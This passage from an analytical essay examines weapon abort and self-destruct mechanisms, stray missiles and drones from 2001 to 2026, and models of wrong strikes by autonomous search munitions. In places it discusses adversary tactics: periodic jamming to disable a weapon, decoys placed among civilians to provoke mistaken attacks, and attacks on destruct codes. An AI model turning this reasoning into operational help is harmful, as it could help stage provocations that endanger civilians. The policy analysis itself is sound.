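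One objection is that an enemy will jam continuously to stay safe. Oktenli replies that giving a weapon full permission on bad evidence doesn't defeat jamming and only "converts uncertainty into permission". He would let the weapon keep every function still supported by sound evidence, so it could navigate, follow a target, relay data or fly to a safe area even when it couldn't attack. It might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

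That reply is persuasive for a weapon near civilians, but slow recovery has a drawback that Oktenli doesn't account for. If permission returned only after 30 seconds of good readings, an enemy could keep the weapon permanently out of action by jamming it for one second in every 30, or about 3% of the time. Oktenli accepts that a defensive gun facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a munition circling over a town. He gives no figures for either, and he offers an engineering principle rather than trial results.

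### Destruct receivers on test ranges

The abort function on test-range missiles and many space rockets already has to meet a strict reliability standard. A radio receiver on board is connected to an explosive charge, so a range safety officer can destroy the missile or rocket if it is about to leave the safe area.

NASA describes how this worked on the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. About five minutes before ignition, ground commands armed a safety device that otherwise kept the charge from firing. To destroy the boosters, the officer would send an "arm" command several times, pause for a second, then send a "fire" command several times. The "fire" command would set off a detonator, which would trigger a shaped charge that cut the motor case open along 70% of its length. Sending each command several times helps if one transmission is missed, and a stray signal is less likely to destroy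 the boosters because two different commands are needed.

The standard is a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning that the system should fail no more than once in 1,000 uses. American launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) apply it separately to the equipment that destroys the rocket and to the equipment that sends the command. If the two fail independently, the chance that both work is

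0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998,

or about two failures in 1,000. As with mines, a direct demonstration of 0.999 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Nobody is going to blow up 3,000 rockets, so the rules ask for a *predicted* reliability. Engineers calculate it from the parts, allowing for storage, transport and handling, and look for any single fault that could disable the system.

The figure doesn't apply on a battlefield. Range staff certify the transmitters beforehand, and no enemy is trying to block the signal. The officer's decision is also easier, because a missile leaving its corridor has to be destroyed whatever lies ahead of it. A wrong decision wastes a test. An army that fitted the same receiver to its weapons would have to consider who else might send the command.

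### A destruct command for nuclear missiles

The United States faced that question over its nuclear missiles. In 1971 it agreed with the Soviet Union that, after an accident, the country responsible would try to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". The physicist Sherman Frankel pointed out that neither this agreement nor two decades of test launches had led the United States to fit destruct receivers to its armed missiles, and he argued in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that it should. Range officers had used the equipment on the shuttle Challenger's boosters after the orbiter was lost, and had come within seconds of using it on a Trident II missile.

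In Frankel's proposal, sensors near the silos and early-warning satellites would detect a launch. Commanders would check whether anyone had authorised it. If not, they would send a destruct code through satellites to the missile, and tell the threatened country where to look. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter on a high satellite would be powerful enough.

Frankel considered a deliberately weak nuclear explosion far above the earth, since other countries could detect its X-rays and know that the warhead was gone. Disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. It might also suspect that a conventional explosion in space was a fake.

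The main objection was that an enemy might obtain the codes. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, which quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, recounts that the US Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to set them all off in flight. The command's leader, General Power, warned that the existence of such a mechanism would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapons into duds. A country that feared this might doubt its own deterrent even if nobody had stolen the codes.

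Frankel answered the objection in stages. An enemy might first try to guess the code. He proposed a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a receiver that accepts only a few attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of success against one missile is

100 ÷ 4.3 billion, or about 1 in 43 million.

If each of 1,000 missiles had its own code, the chance of losing any of them to a guessed code would be about 1 in 43,000.

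An enemy might instead intercept a new code on its way from the missile to the control centre. Frankel's solution was to combine the code with a second random number, the key, which both ends already hold. The sender writes 1 where the digits of code and key match and 0 where they differ, so the code 011010 and the key 110110 give 010011. Someone who intercepts 010011 learns nothing about the code, but the control centre can combine it with the key in the same way to get 011010 back.

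Theft of the codes by a spy is harder to rule out. Frankel suggested changing the codes regularly, storing them in separate groups and splitting each one between several places, so that a single traitor could compromise few missiles or none. He conceded that this could not eliminate the risk. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk.

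So he added a second code, which would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. The receivers would stay on in peacetime and in a crisis, when an accidental launch is the main fear. Once a president had irrevocably decided to attack, commanders would send the second code, after which a stolen destruct code would have no effect.

This is a good answer to the fear of losing the whole arsenal, but it works by giving up the abort function. After the disable code arrives, no one can stop the missile, even if the order to attack rested on a false alarm. A rogue officer who had the code could also make an unauthorised launch unstoppable. Frankel recommended that senior commanders keep the code even when they had delegated launch authority.

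Retired submarine commanders also objected to Frankel's proposal, telling him that the equipment would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable. It might also change how leaders behave under a policy of launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles before the enemy's have landed. Frankel thought that a destruct command would give leaders about 20 extra minutes to check whether the attack was real, making the policy a more credible deterrent. But a leader who expects to be able to cancel may launch on weaker evidence, and the other side would have to decide how to respond during the same 20 minutes.

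The idea persisted after the Cold War. According to Cole (2001), former US senator Sam Nunn proposed destruct devices for the missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries in 2001, as a cheaper and more effective protection against accidental launches than missile defence.

### Stopping or continuing on silence

Frankel's missile would continue its attack if it received no signal. An enemy could prevent an abort by jamming the receiver, but would need the code to disarm the missile, so the debate about it was about secrecy. The debate about drones is about jamming, because if a munition aborts whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link and doesn't need to steal the abort code.

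A simple example shows the drawbacks of each design. Suppose an army makes 1,000 drone attacks, of which 20 are mistakes that the operators would abort if they could, and the link is as likely to fail in a mistaken attack as in any other.

| Attacks in which the link fails | Good attacks lost by stopping on silence | Mistaken attacks nobody can stop if drones continue on silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 1 |
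| 80% | 784 | 16 |

In both rows, the army gives up 49 good attacks for each mistake it prevents, but heavier jamming raises the total number it gives up. An army might accept losing 49 good attacks in 1,000 for the sake of safety, but almost certainly not 784. This helps explain why, as jamming has spread, armies have moved towards letting munitions continue when the link goes silent, even if they care about mistakes as much as before.

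A designer can limit the problems caused by a lost link by making the response depend on the stage of the attack. A munition might finish an attack on a target that a person has confirmed, but stop looking for new ones when it loses contact. This would prevent it from choosing targets alone for the next two hours, but it would still hit a bus that drove up to the confirmed target after the link failed.

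The calculation also assumes that link failures are unrelated to mistakes, which isn't true when someone wants the mistake to happen. The militia with the false radar on the customs post could jam the link as the munition dived. If the munition was designed to continue its attack after losing the link, the operator couldn't call it off. If it was designed to abort, jamming would save the customs post, so the militia would have to leave the link open and hope that the operator was fooled too.

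## What happened when missiles and drones flew on past their targets?

In the two deadliest cases below, an air-defence missile apparently failed to destroy itself. One hit an airliner in 2001 and killed 78 people, and the other killed two men in a Polish village in 2022. In the other cases, the weapon had no known self-destruct mechanism, or nobody could establish whether the mechanism had worked. Governments responded with protests, inquiries, dismissals and closed consulates, but none retaliated with force.

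### How a missile destroys itself

An air-defence missile that misses still carries a live warhead and often comes down in the country that fired it. Many therefore have a mechanism that sets off the warhead in the air. This also stops an enemy from recovering and studying an intact missile.

The simplest trigger is a clock that starts at launch. It needs no outside signal, but it must be set for the longest flight on which the missile might still hit something. Suppose a missile averages 1 km per second and can reach a target 75 km away. Its timer must run for at least 75 seconds. If the missile misses a target at 30 km, it has 45 seconds left and could fly up to another 45 km.

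Designers can shorten that flight by adding other triggers. Many missiles steer by commands from the ground or by the reflection of a radar beam, so the mechanism can fire when the signal has been missing for a few seconds. It can also fire when the distance to the target starts to grow, which means the missile has gone past.

None of these triggers detects that a missile is heading for the wrong target. A missile closing on an airliner still has a signal to follow, the distance is shrinking, and its timer may have minutes left.

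Self-destruction is also less suited to weapons that attack places on the ground. A cruise missile or long-range drone flies to a set of coordinates and explodes there, so it doesn't pass its target. It could destroy itself on leaving a permitted area, but only if its navigation still worked well enough to detect that it had left.

### An airliner over the Black Sea, 2001

On 4 October 2001, during an exercise with Russia on the Crimean coast, Ukrainian forces fired an S-200, a large Soviet-designed air-defence missile, at a target drone. The missile should have destroyed itself if it had nothing to hit.

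According to initial American military assessments, a newer S-300 missile fired at the same time destroyed the drone. The S-200 flew on, locked onto a Siberia Airlines Tu-154 about 250 km further away and exploded roughly 15 metres above it. The airliner was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. All 66 passengers and 12 crew died.

This could have happened because the S-200 follows the reflection of a radar beam that a ground station points at the target. When the drone broke up, its reflection would have faded, and the missile should have destroyed itself after losing guidance. But if the beam also lit up a distant airliner, the missile would have had a new reflection to follow.

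A timer at its normal setting would have helped little. Soviet designers built the S-200 to hit aircraft more than 200 km away, so it needed a flight time of several minutes. At 1 to 2 km per second, the missile would have covered the extra 250 km in two to four minutes. The drone was much closer than the targets the S-200 was built for, so a much shorter setting for the exercise might have saved the airliner, if the missile allowed one.

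Russia and Ukraine initially denied that a missile had brought down the airliner. Less than a month after the attacks of 11 September, Russian officials at first suspected terrorism. They called the American account "unworthy of attention", and President Putin said that the weapons in the exercise could not have reached the airliner's route. The Ukrainian military said that its missile had successfully self-destructed, which was difficult to disprove quickly because debris from a missile that explodes over the sea sinks.

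Ukraine took nine days to accept that its missile had probably hit the aircraft. The Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body that investigates air accidents in former Soviet states, later reached the same conclusion. Ukraine's defence minister lost his job, and the country reportedly stopped testing missiles of this kind for seven years. It paid $200,000 for each victim, or $15.6 million in all, but did not accept legal liability. In 2007 a Kyiv appeals court ruled that the military was not liable.

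### A missile lost over Estonia, 2018

On 7 August 2018, a Spanish Eurofighter accidentally fired an AMRAAM, an American radar-guided air-to-air missile, while training over southern Estonia. The jet belonged to the NATO mission that patrols Baltic airspace. The missile carried up to 10 kg of explosive.

Estonia's defence forces said the AMRAAM had a self-destruct function for such situations but might have reached the ground anyway. Nobody found out whether it had self-destructed. The missile's last known position was about 40 km north of Tartu, in a region of forest and bog. Teams searched from the air and on foot but did not find it. No injuries or damage were reported.

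A fruitless search is weak evidence that the mechanism worked, because a missile buried in a bog is hard to find, as are small fragments scattered over a forest. Estonia had to keep warning people not to touch anything that looked like part of a missile.

The political response was quick and mild. Spain acknowledged the launch the same day and opened an investigation. Estonia suspended allied training flights in its airspace but let the air patrols continue. The two countries are allies, the pilot knew at once what had happened, and it was clear whose missile it was.

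### An Indian missile in Pakistan, 2022

India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed rivals, so the launch on 9 March 2022 could have been far more dangerous. Pakistan's air-defence centre detected a fast object inside India at 6:43 p.m. The object turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and hit the ground near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. It damaged civilian property but caused no casualties.

Unnamed sources soon told journalists that the weapon was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, and the Indian Air Force said the same in August. According to Indian press reports, India fits self-destruct mechanisms to its strategic missiles but not to conventional ones such as the BrahMos. The Indian authorities have not confirmed this. If the reports are right, only the missile's fuel limited how far it could fly.

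A Pakistani air force officer said the missile covered 124 km inside Pakistan in three minutes and 44 seconds, which works out at about 550 metres per second. It had therefore spent roughly three minutes over India after Pakistan first detected it. An Indian officer with a destruct command, like the one Frankel proposed for nuclear missiles, would have had about that long to recognise the mistake and bring the missile down on Indian soil. A range safety officer, who watches every launch with a hand near the switch, could do that, but it is much less certain that an air force unit could when nobody had planned a launch.

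Pakistan said its air force had "initiated requisite tactical actions" while it tracked the missile. India gave no public explanation for two days. On 11 March its defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction, called the launch deeply regrettable and announced an inquiry. Pakistan summoned India's envoy, rejected an internal inquiry and demanded a joint one. The United States said it had no indication that the launch was anything but an accident, while China urged the two countries to set up a way to notify each other.

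In August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. It had first blamed a malfunction, which would call for a different remedy. Pakistan refused to accept that the matter was closed and again demanded a joint investigation.

### Two deaths at Przewodów, 2022

On 15 November 2022, Russia launched 96 missiles and drones at Ukraine, its largest attack until then. At about 3:40 p.m., a missile exploded at a grain dryer in Przewodów, a Polish village about 8 km from the border. It killed two men, Bogusław Wos and Bogdan Ciupek.

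The missile was an S-300 that Ukraine had fired at an incoming Russian missile. Two days later Jakub Kumoch, an adviser to Poland's president, said it had missed and its self-destruct system had not worked. Polish prosecutors concluded in September 2023 that the missile had gone out of control. They did not publicly explain why it failed to destroy itself, so Kumoch's early statement remains the main evidence about the self-destruct system.

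Even a working mechanism might have acted too late. At 1 km per second, the missile would have flown from the border to Przewodów in eight seconds, so a timer with ten seconds left when the missile crossed into Poland would not have saved the two men.

For some hours, the explosion looked like a possible Russian attack on a NATO member. Radio reports described two rockets. The Polish foreign ministry called the projectile "Russian-produced", which was accurate but did not show who had fired it, because both sides use Soviet-designed S-300s. Poland summoned the Russian ambassador, put some military units on higher alert and discussed invoking Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which members consult when one of them feels threatened.

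That evening, President Zelensky of Ukraine said Russian missiles had hit Poland and called it a significant escalation. Russia denied responsibility and alleged a deliberate provocation. President Biden said the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia, and American intelligence officials thought Ukraine had probably fired it. The next day, President Duda of Poland called the explosion a tragic accident.

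Poland and its allies reached the right answer in about a day, although the government they were supporting disputed it. Zelensky first said he had no doubt that the missile wasn't Ukrainian, but a day later he said he didn't know what had happened. In 2025, an interviewer asked Duda whether Zelensky had pressed him to say that the missile was Russian. Duda replied, "you could say that", and said he saw it as an attempt to draw Poland into the war.

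If Duda is right, an accident nearly served the purpose of a provoked engagement. Ukraine was at war and had a reason to want Poland to blame Russia. But Zelensky may have believed what he said, since Russia was bombarding Ukraine at the time and early reports from Poland also suggested that Russia was responsible.

### Drones over Poland, 2025

Starting on the night of 9 September 2025, drones crossed into Poland for more than seven hours. Polish prosecutors eventually counted over 30, which had come down in 27 places. At least some were Gerberas, a cheap Russian type made partly of foam. Those that Poland recovered carried no explosives, and prosecutors described them as decoys.

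There is no sign that any self-destruct or lost-link function stopped the drones at the border. Allied jets shot down no more than four, and the rest flew on until they crashed. They did little harm mainly because they had no warheads, and leaving out the warhead protects people on the ground more dependably than any timer.

The worst damage came from a missile that a Polish F-16 fired at one of the drones. The missile, an AMRAAM, the same type that went missing over Estonia, went astray and wrecked the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. It had not self-destructed in the air, and it did not explode when it hit the house. Poland at first listed the village among the places damaged by Russian drones, and Prime Minister Tusk later faced accusations of covering up the missile's origin.

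Poland invoked Article 4, restricted flights along its eastern border and took the matter to the UN Security Council. Within three days NATO began Operation Eastern Sentry, which brought more aircraft and air defences to the alliance's eastern border.

Russia said the drones it used that night could not have reached Poland. Belarus, which had warned Poland that drones were approaching, said jamming had sent them off course. Jamming can do that, but it is a poor explanation for so many drones in one night. Some of them also carried Polish SIM cards, which suggests that someone expected them to use Polish phone networks. The defence analysts Justin Bronk and Justin Crump judged the incursion almost certainly deliberate.

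### Stray drones in 2026

Most of the drones that strayed into Finland and the Baltic states in 2026 seem to have been Ukrainian. In March, Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, close to the Estonian and Finnish borders. Russia was jamming satellite navigation there, and some of the drones ended up in the wrong country:

- On 25 March, a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, about 2 km from Russia, without hurting anyone or interrupting the power supply.
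- On 29 March, two drones came down near Kouvola in Finland. One was a Ukrainian AN-196 with its warhead intact, which the Finnish authorities blew up. Ukraine apologised the next day.
- On 7 May, a drone exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, about 40 km from Russia, and damaged four empty tanks.

Neither Ukraine nor Russia has said much about what its long-range drones do when they go off course. The warhead at Kouvola shows that the AN-196 either had no self-destruct function or had one that failed. Lithuanian bomb-disposal teams also dealt with explosives on a Ukrainian drone that crashed in the Utena district in May.

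It is unclear which trigger would have helped. At 200 km/h, a drone covers the 2 km from the Russian border to Auvere in 36 seconds, and no timer on a flight of many hours could be that precise. The drone at Rēzekne would have needed about 12 minutes to get there from the border, which is enough time for a mechanism that detected the crossing to act. But a drone that jamming had sent into Latvia might not have had a reliable position to compare with the border.

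RT's *NATO member asks Ukraine to add self-destruct function to stray drones* reports that Romania's Defence Minister, Radu Miruta, asked Ukraine in June 2026 to program its naval drones to destroy themselves if they entered Romanian waters. By RT's account, a drifting Ukrainian drone had just exploded in the port of Constanța. RT is Russian state media with a motive to publicise quarrels between Ukraine and its neighbours, so the story needs confirmation. The idea resembles the 1907 rule that moored mines must become harmless when they break loose, though near a harbour it would be better for a boat full of explosives to disarm itself than to blow up.

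The Baltic governments mostly blamed Russia, both for the war and for the jamming. After a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*), Latvia blamed the incursion on Russian electronic warfare. According to CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* (2026), the series of incursions was adding to fears that the war would spread. Russia accused the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace, which they denied.

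Latvia's own leaders faced the most serious political consequences. The defence minister resigned over the failure to stop the drones at Rēzekne, and the crisis contributed to the prime minister's resignation. Latvian officials did not rule out that Russia had sent captured Ukrainian drones as a provocation.

Whether these engagements were misdirected or provoked depends on why Russia was jamming the drones. If it was only protecting the ports, the drones' arrival in NATO countries was a side effect. The Lithuanian military specialist Vaidotas Malinionis instead thinks Russia disrupts the drones to pressure its neighbours with the resulting incidents.

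Romania had a more serious incident with a Russian drone on 29 May 2026. A Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed, hit the roof of an apartment building in Galați, exploded and set a flat on fire. A woman and her son were injured, and about 70 other residents fled. Two jets and a helicopter were already in the air, and a crew had seen the drone but lost it.

Romania summoned the Russian ambassador within hours, then closed Russia's consulate in Constanța and expelled the consul. Russia closed a Romanian consulate in return. President Putin said the drone was Ukrainian and asked Romania to hand over the wreckage for analysis. Romania refused and pointed to a Cyrillic inscription of the kind found on Geran-2s.

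The incursions continued into the autumn. On 18 October a drone apparently exploded in northern Lithuania (Euronews, *Possible drone explosion in northern Lithuania near Latvian border*, 2026), and Ukraine later expressed regret. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10 November, and that all three Baltic states briefly told people to take shelter.

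That night a drone crossed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia and then left for Russia. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that an Italian jet fired one missile over Lithuania, which missed, and that technical trouble ended the second attempt there. Another Italian missile had missed a drone over Romania in July. After each miss, a live missile flies on over a country at peace, and its self-destruct mechanism has to prevent a repeat of the damage at Wyryki-Wola.

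### How much the cases can tell us

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Self-destruct mechanism | Did it work? | Harm | Did the side that fired it admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-200, Black Sea, 2001 | Yes | No, according to American officials | 78 dead | After nine days |
| AMRAAM, Estonia, 2018 | Yes | Unknown | None reported | The same day |
| BrahMos, Pakistan, 2022 | None, according to press reports | – | Damaged property | After two days |
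| S-300, Przewodów, 2022 | Yes | No, according to a Polish official | 2 dead | Not in the first days |
| Over 30 drones, Poland, 2025 | None known | – | A house, hit by a Polish missile | No |
| AN-196 drone, Finland, 2026 | None known | – | None | The next day |
| Geran-2 drone, Galați, 2026 | None known | – | 2 injured | No |

The harm depended largely on luck. The Indian missile, which apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, flew 124 km into Pakistan and hurt nobody. The S-300 had a self-destruct mechanism, but it travelled 8 km into Poland and killed two people who happened to be at the grain dryer.

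We can't tell from the table how often self-destruct mechanisms fail, because a missile that misses and blows itself up at high altitude rarely leads to an inquiry or a headline. If 1,000 missiles missed their targets and 1% of their mechanisms failed, ten live missiles would come down, most of them in fields, and perhaps one would kill somebody. The news would be the same if 10,000 missiles missed and 0.1% of the mechanisms failed. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how many missiles missed, which armies at war don't publish.

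Failures are undercounted, because some wreckage goes unfound for months. In April 2023 a rider found the remains of a Russian Kh-55 cruise missile in a forest near Bydgoszcz, in northern Poland. It had probably flown about 500 km across the country the previous December, and air defences had lost track of it. One of the Gerberas was found in a Polish mine in March 2026.

The political record is just as selective. Most of these weapons strayed by accident, and they arrived alone or in small numbers. Nobody had to decide within minutes whether to strike back, so Poland could examine fragments overnight and Pakistan could wait two days for India's explanation. These cases are weak evidence of what would happen if a missile landed during a crisis in which one side already expected an attack.

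They also don't show how governments would respond to a provocation that succeeded. In the nearest examples, officials suspect intent but can't prove it. On 20 November 2026, three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles came down in south-eastern Poland, one of them in a field about 50 km from the Ukrainian border. Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz called it a provocation, and Tusk hinted that Russia was reacting to a military exercise led by Britain and France. But the landing site alone doesn't show whether a commander sent a missile across the border as a warning or its navigation failed.

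## How much damage can a time or scope limit prevent?

A time limit can prevent most wrong attacks when they are rare accidents, but almost none when someone has filled the search area with convincing decoys. A cap on the number of munitions released still limits the damage when there are decoys, because a single-use munition can hit only one wrong object. A simple model shows how quickly a time limit becomes less effective and how an abort function can help.

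### A model of wrong attacks

Suppose an army sends munitions to look for armoured vehicles in an area that contains none. The munitions fly over tractors, lorries and harvesters, and each attacks the first object its software mistakes for a target. The values below are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Search speed | 100 km/h |
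| w | Width of the strip of ground that the sensor covers | 0.5 km |
| ρ | Density of objects that the software could mistake for targets | 0.2 per km² |
| p | Chance that the software mistakes any one of them for a target | 0.02 |
| T | Time limit on the search | 0.5, 2 or 6 hours |
| λ | Wrong attacks per hour of searching | 0.2 |

The last value follows from the first four:

λ = v × w × ρ × p = 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.2 per hour.

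The munition scans 50 square kilometres an hour. In that time it passes ten objects that it might mistake for targets, and it has a 2% chance of attacking each one. On average, it would make its first mistaken attack after five hours.

To find the chance of a mistake within two hours, it helps to go minute by minute. At 0.2 wrong attacks per hour, the chance of one in any given minute is 1 in 300. The munition gets through two hours without a mistake only if it gets through all 120 minutes, and 299/300 multiplied by itself 120 times is about 67%. That leaves a 33% chance of a wrong strike. With ever shorter intervals, the calculation becomes

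chance of a wrong strike by time T = 1 − exp(−λT),

where exp(−λT) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λT.

The chance that a munition makes a wrong strike is about 10% with a half-hour limit, 33% with a two-hour limit and 70% with a six-hour limit. If the army releases 100 munitions, it should expect about 23 fewer wrong strikes with a half-hour limit than with a two-hour limit. But the shorter limit also removes three-quarters of the search time, which the army may need if the real targets are hiding.

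### Real estimates of false attacks

The formula comes from research at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, a military graduate school, on small munitions that would search for vehicles on their own. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, multiplies the density of confusing objects by the chance of attacking each one and calls the result the false target attack rate. In the example above, this rate is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 per square kilometre.

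Jacques ran simulations with rates between 0.005 and 0.05 wrong attacks per square kilometre. At 50 square kilometres an hour, those rates would give between 0.25 and 2.5 wrong attacks per hour, so 0.2 per hour is slightly below his lowest figure. But he chose the rates to test a simulation and did not measure them on a weapon. He also stressed that the rate depends on the place as well as the software. A munition looking for a command van near a motorway junction will meet many more similar objects than one looking for a Scud missile launcher in a desert.

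Jacques's main concern was wasted munitions, since a munition that hits a tractor can't go on to hit a tank. This gives an army a reason to want fewer false attacks even if it doesn't care about tractors. For example, a munition might search 50 square kilometres for one target, which it recognises 80% of the time and destroys in 80% of attacks. By his formula, its chance of success is 57% at the lower false-attack rate and 23% at the higher one.

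Requiring a closer match before the software attacks can reduce false attacks, but it also makes the munition miss more real targets. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated this trade-off for a munition that would be expected to pass 25 false targets while searching for a real one. The setting most likely to hit the real target had a 53.5% chance of success and a 31.8% chance of a false attack. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20% reduced the chance of success only to 48.3%. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, studied the same kind of trade-off.

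Kish and colleagues also found that a time limit can lead to more false attacks if the software can change its threshold during the flight and nobody caps false attacks. The best strategy is then to become less selective as time runs out. Early in the search, a false attack wastes a munition that might have found the real target later. In the last moments, no time remains to search, so the best strategy is to attack anything that might be a target, a tactic they call "go for broke". In the model, p rises from about 0.02 towards 1.

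A designer can avoid this with little loss of performance, because in that scenario a changing threshold was at most 3.4% better than the best fixed one. Any time limit on a munition that selects its own targets should therefore come with a fixed threshold or a strict cap on the chance of a false attack.

### What decoys do to a time limit

Armies already use decoys to waste an enemy's weapons. In *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory*, Schulz (2003) expected enemies to mix decoys with real vehicles to confuse searching munitions. A party that wanted to provoke an attack could put decoys among civilians instead.

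Suppose the defender places 25 decoys in an area of 50 square kilometres, or 0.5 per square kilometre, and each has an 80% chance of fooling the software. Although the munition is unchanged, the false target attack rate rises from 0.004 to about 0.4 per square kilometre, and λ rises from 0.2 to about 20 per hour.

The table gives the expected number of wrong strikes from 100 munitions, with a middle case in which λ is 2.

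| Wrong attacks per hour (λ) | Half-hour limit | Two-hour limit | Six-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 33 | 70 |
| 2 | 63 | 98 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the decoys in place, a munition strikes a wrong target after three minutes on average, so a half-hour limit prevents almost none of these strikes. To bring the chance of a wrong strike back down to 10%, the army would have to limit the search to 19 seconds. The munition would cover only about 530 metres in that time, which leaves it little ground to search.

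A time limit is useful only if it is much shorter than the average time to a mistake, 1/λ, which is five hours in the top row, half an hour in the middle row and three minutes in the bottom row. Whoever sets the limit has to guess λ in advance, and an enemy can change λ afterwards.

A cap on the number of munitions released doesn't depend on that guess. If the army releases ten instead of 100, it can cause at most ten wrong strikes, however many decoys there are and however badly the software performs. But it can also hit at most ten real targets, even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

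### An abort that comes late

An abort can stop munitions that still have hours of fuel, but only those that haven't yet struck. Suppose λ is 2 per hour, the time limit is two hours, and 15 minutes into the search operators send an abort command that reaches 80% of the munitions still flying.

After 15 minutes, 39 of the 100 munitions have already hit a wrong target. The abort command stops 49 of the other 61. Nearly all of the remaining 12 hit a wrong target before their time runs out, so the total is about 51 wrong strikes, compared with 98 without the abort.

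| Wrong attacks per hour (λ) | No abort | Abort after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33 | 10 |
| 2 | 98 | 51 |
| 20 | 100 | 99 |

In the middle case, the command's speed matters more than its reach. There would be 39 wrong strikes if it reached every munition but still took 15 minutes, and 32 if it reached only 80% of them but took five minutes.

Most of the 15 minutes would probably be spent working out what was happening. With 100 munitions in the air and λ at 2, the first wrong strike comes after an average of 18 seconds, but someone then has to learn what the munition hit, decide that it wasn't an isolated error and find a person with authority to stop the rest. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the think tank CNAS, gives examples of how long skilled people take to diagnose a failing machine. On Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground controllers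 took 17 minutes to trace strange instrument readings to their source. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.

The 80% figure is also too high if whoever placed the decoys has a jammer. If no munition receives the command, the number of wrong strikes returns to 98.

### Weapons that can fire again

Everything so far assumes that a munition makes only one mistake. Scharre's report is mainly about what happens when a weapon makes more than one. He defines a weapon's *damage potential* as the damage it could do, if it went wrong, before a person could correct it. This depends on the weapon's power, the environment, how fast and how far it can attack, how much ammunition it carries and how long the correction takes.

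He compares four weapons that hunt radars. The HARM and the Harpy can each hit only one radar. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. A person must approve every target for only one of these drones. All four weapons could use the same sensor and software, and so make the same mistake.

A person picks a particular radar for the HARM before launch. If both weapons scanned ground at the rate in the model, with λ at 0.2, a HARM would have a 1.5% chance of a wrong strike in its 4.5 minutes and a Harpy a 39% chance in its 2.5 hours. If a HARM hits the wrong target, its crew can decline to fire another. A Harpy's crew can do the same, but may be unable to recall those already in the air. A person approving the other drone's shots has a chance to notice the error between them, while the fully autonomous drone could keep hitting wrong targets until it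 ran out of missiles.

The next table shows the size of that difference for 100 single-use munitions and 100 autonomous drones that carry eight missiles each, when both encounter false targets at the same rate.

| Wrong attacks per hour (λ) | Munitions, half an hour | Munitions, two hours | Drones, half an hour | Drones, two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 33 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 63 | 98 | 100 | 397 |
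| 20 | 100 | 100 | 754 | 800 |

When mistakes are rare, the two weapons do similar harm, since few of either kind make more than one mistake. In the middle row, the drones do about four times as much harm in two hours. A time limit there prevents about 300 wrong strikes by drones, compared with 35 by munitions. With the decoys in place, the drones use up most of their missiles within half an hour, and only the number of missiles they carry limits the damage. A cap of ten aircraft would allow ten wrong strikes by munitions but 80 by drones, so the cap has to count warheads.

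Decker (2004), in *Decision Factors for Cooperative Multiple Warhead UAV Target Classification and Attack*, had already extended the false-target analysis to drones with several warheads, deriving their chances of success among a mixture of targets and false targets.

Scharre's evidence from combat comes from the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003. On 24 March, a battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile. The device that should have recognised a friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. Crews then kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic engagements. On 2 April, a false missile track led an operator to return one battery to readiness without realising that it could then fire by itself. The battery fired a missile that killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

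Scharre concludes that people kept two accidents from becoming many by stopping the system once they saw it was failing. That seems right, but a halt protects people only until someone lifts it, and the F/A-18 pilot died nine days after the first accident, when everyone involved knew about the danger.

One objection to damage potential is that it measures how bad a failure could be but not how likely it is. A drone with eight missiles and excellent software may kill fewer bystanders over a war than a single-use munition with poor software. Scharre accepts that risk includes both severity and likelihood, but he doubts that anyone can estimate small probabilities well enough to rely on the estimates. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000.

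In the model, a thousandfold error of that kind would mean that λ is 20 instead of 0.02. With a half-hour limit and 100 munitions, an army that expected one wrong strike would get 100. It would have done better to base the number of munitions on how many wrong strikes it could tolerate if the estimate were worthless.

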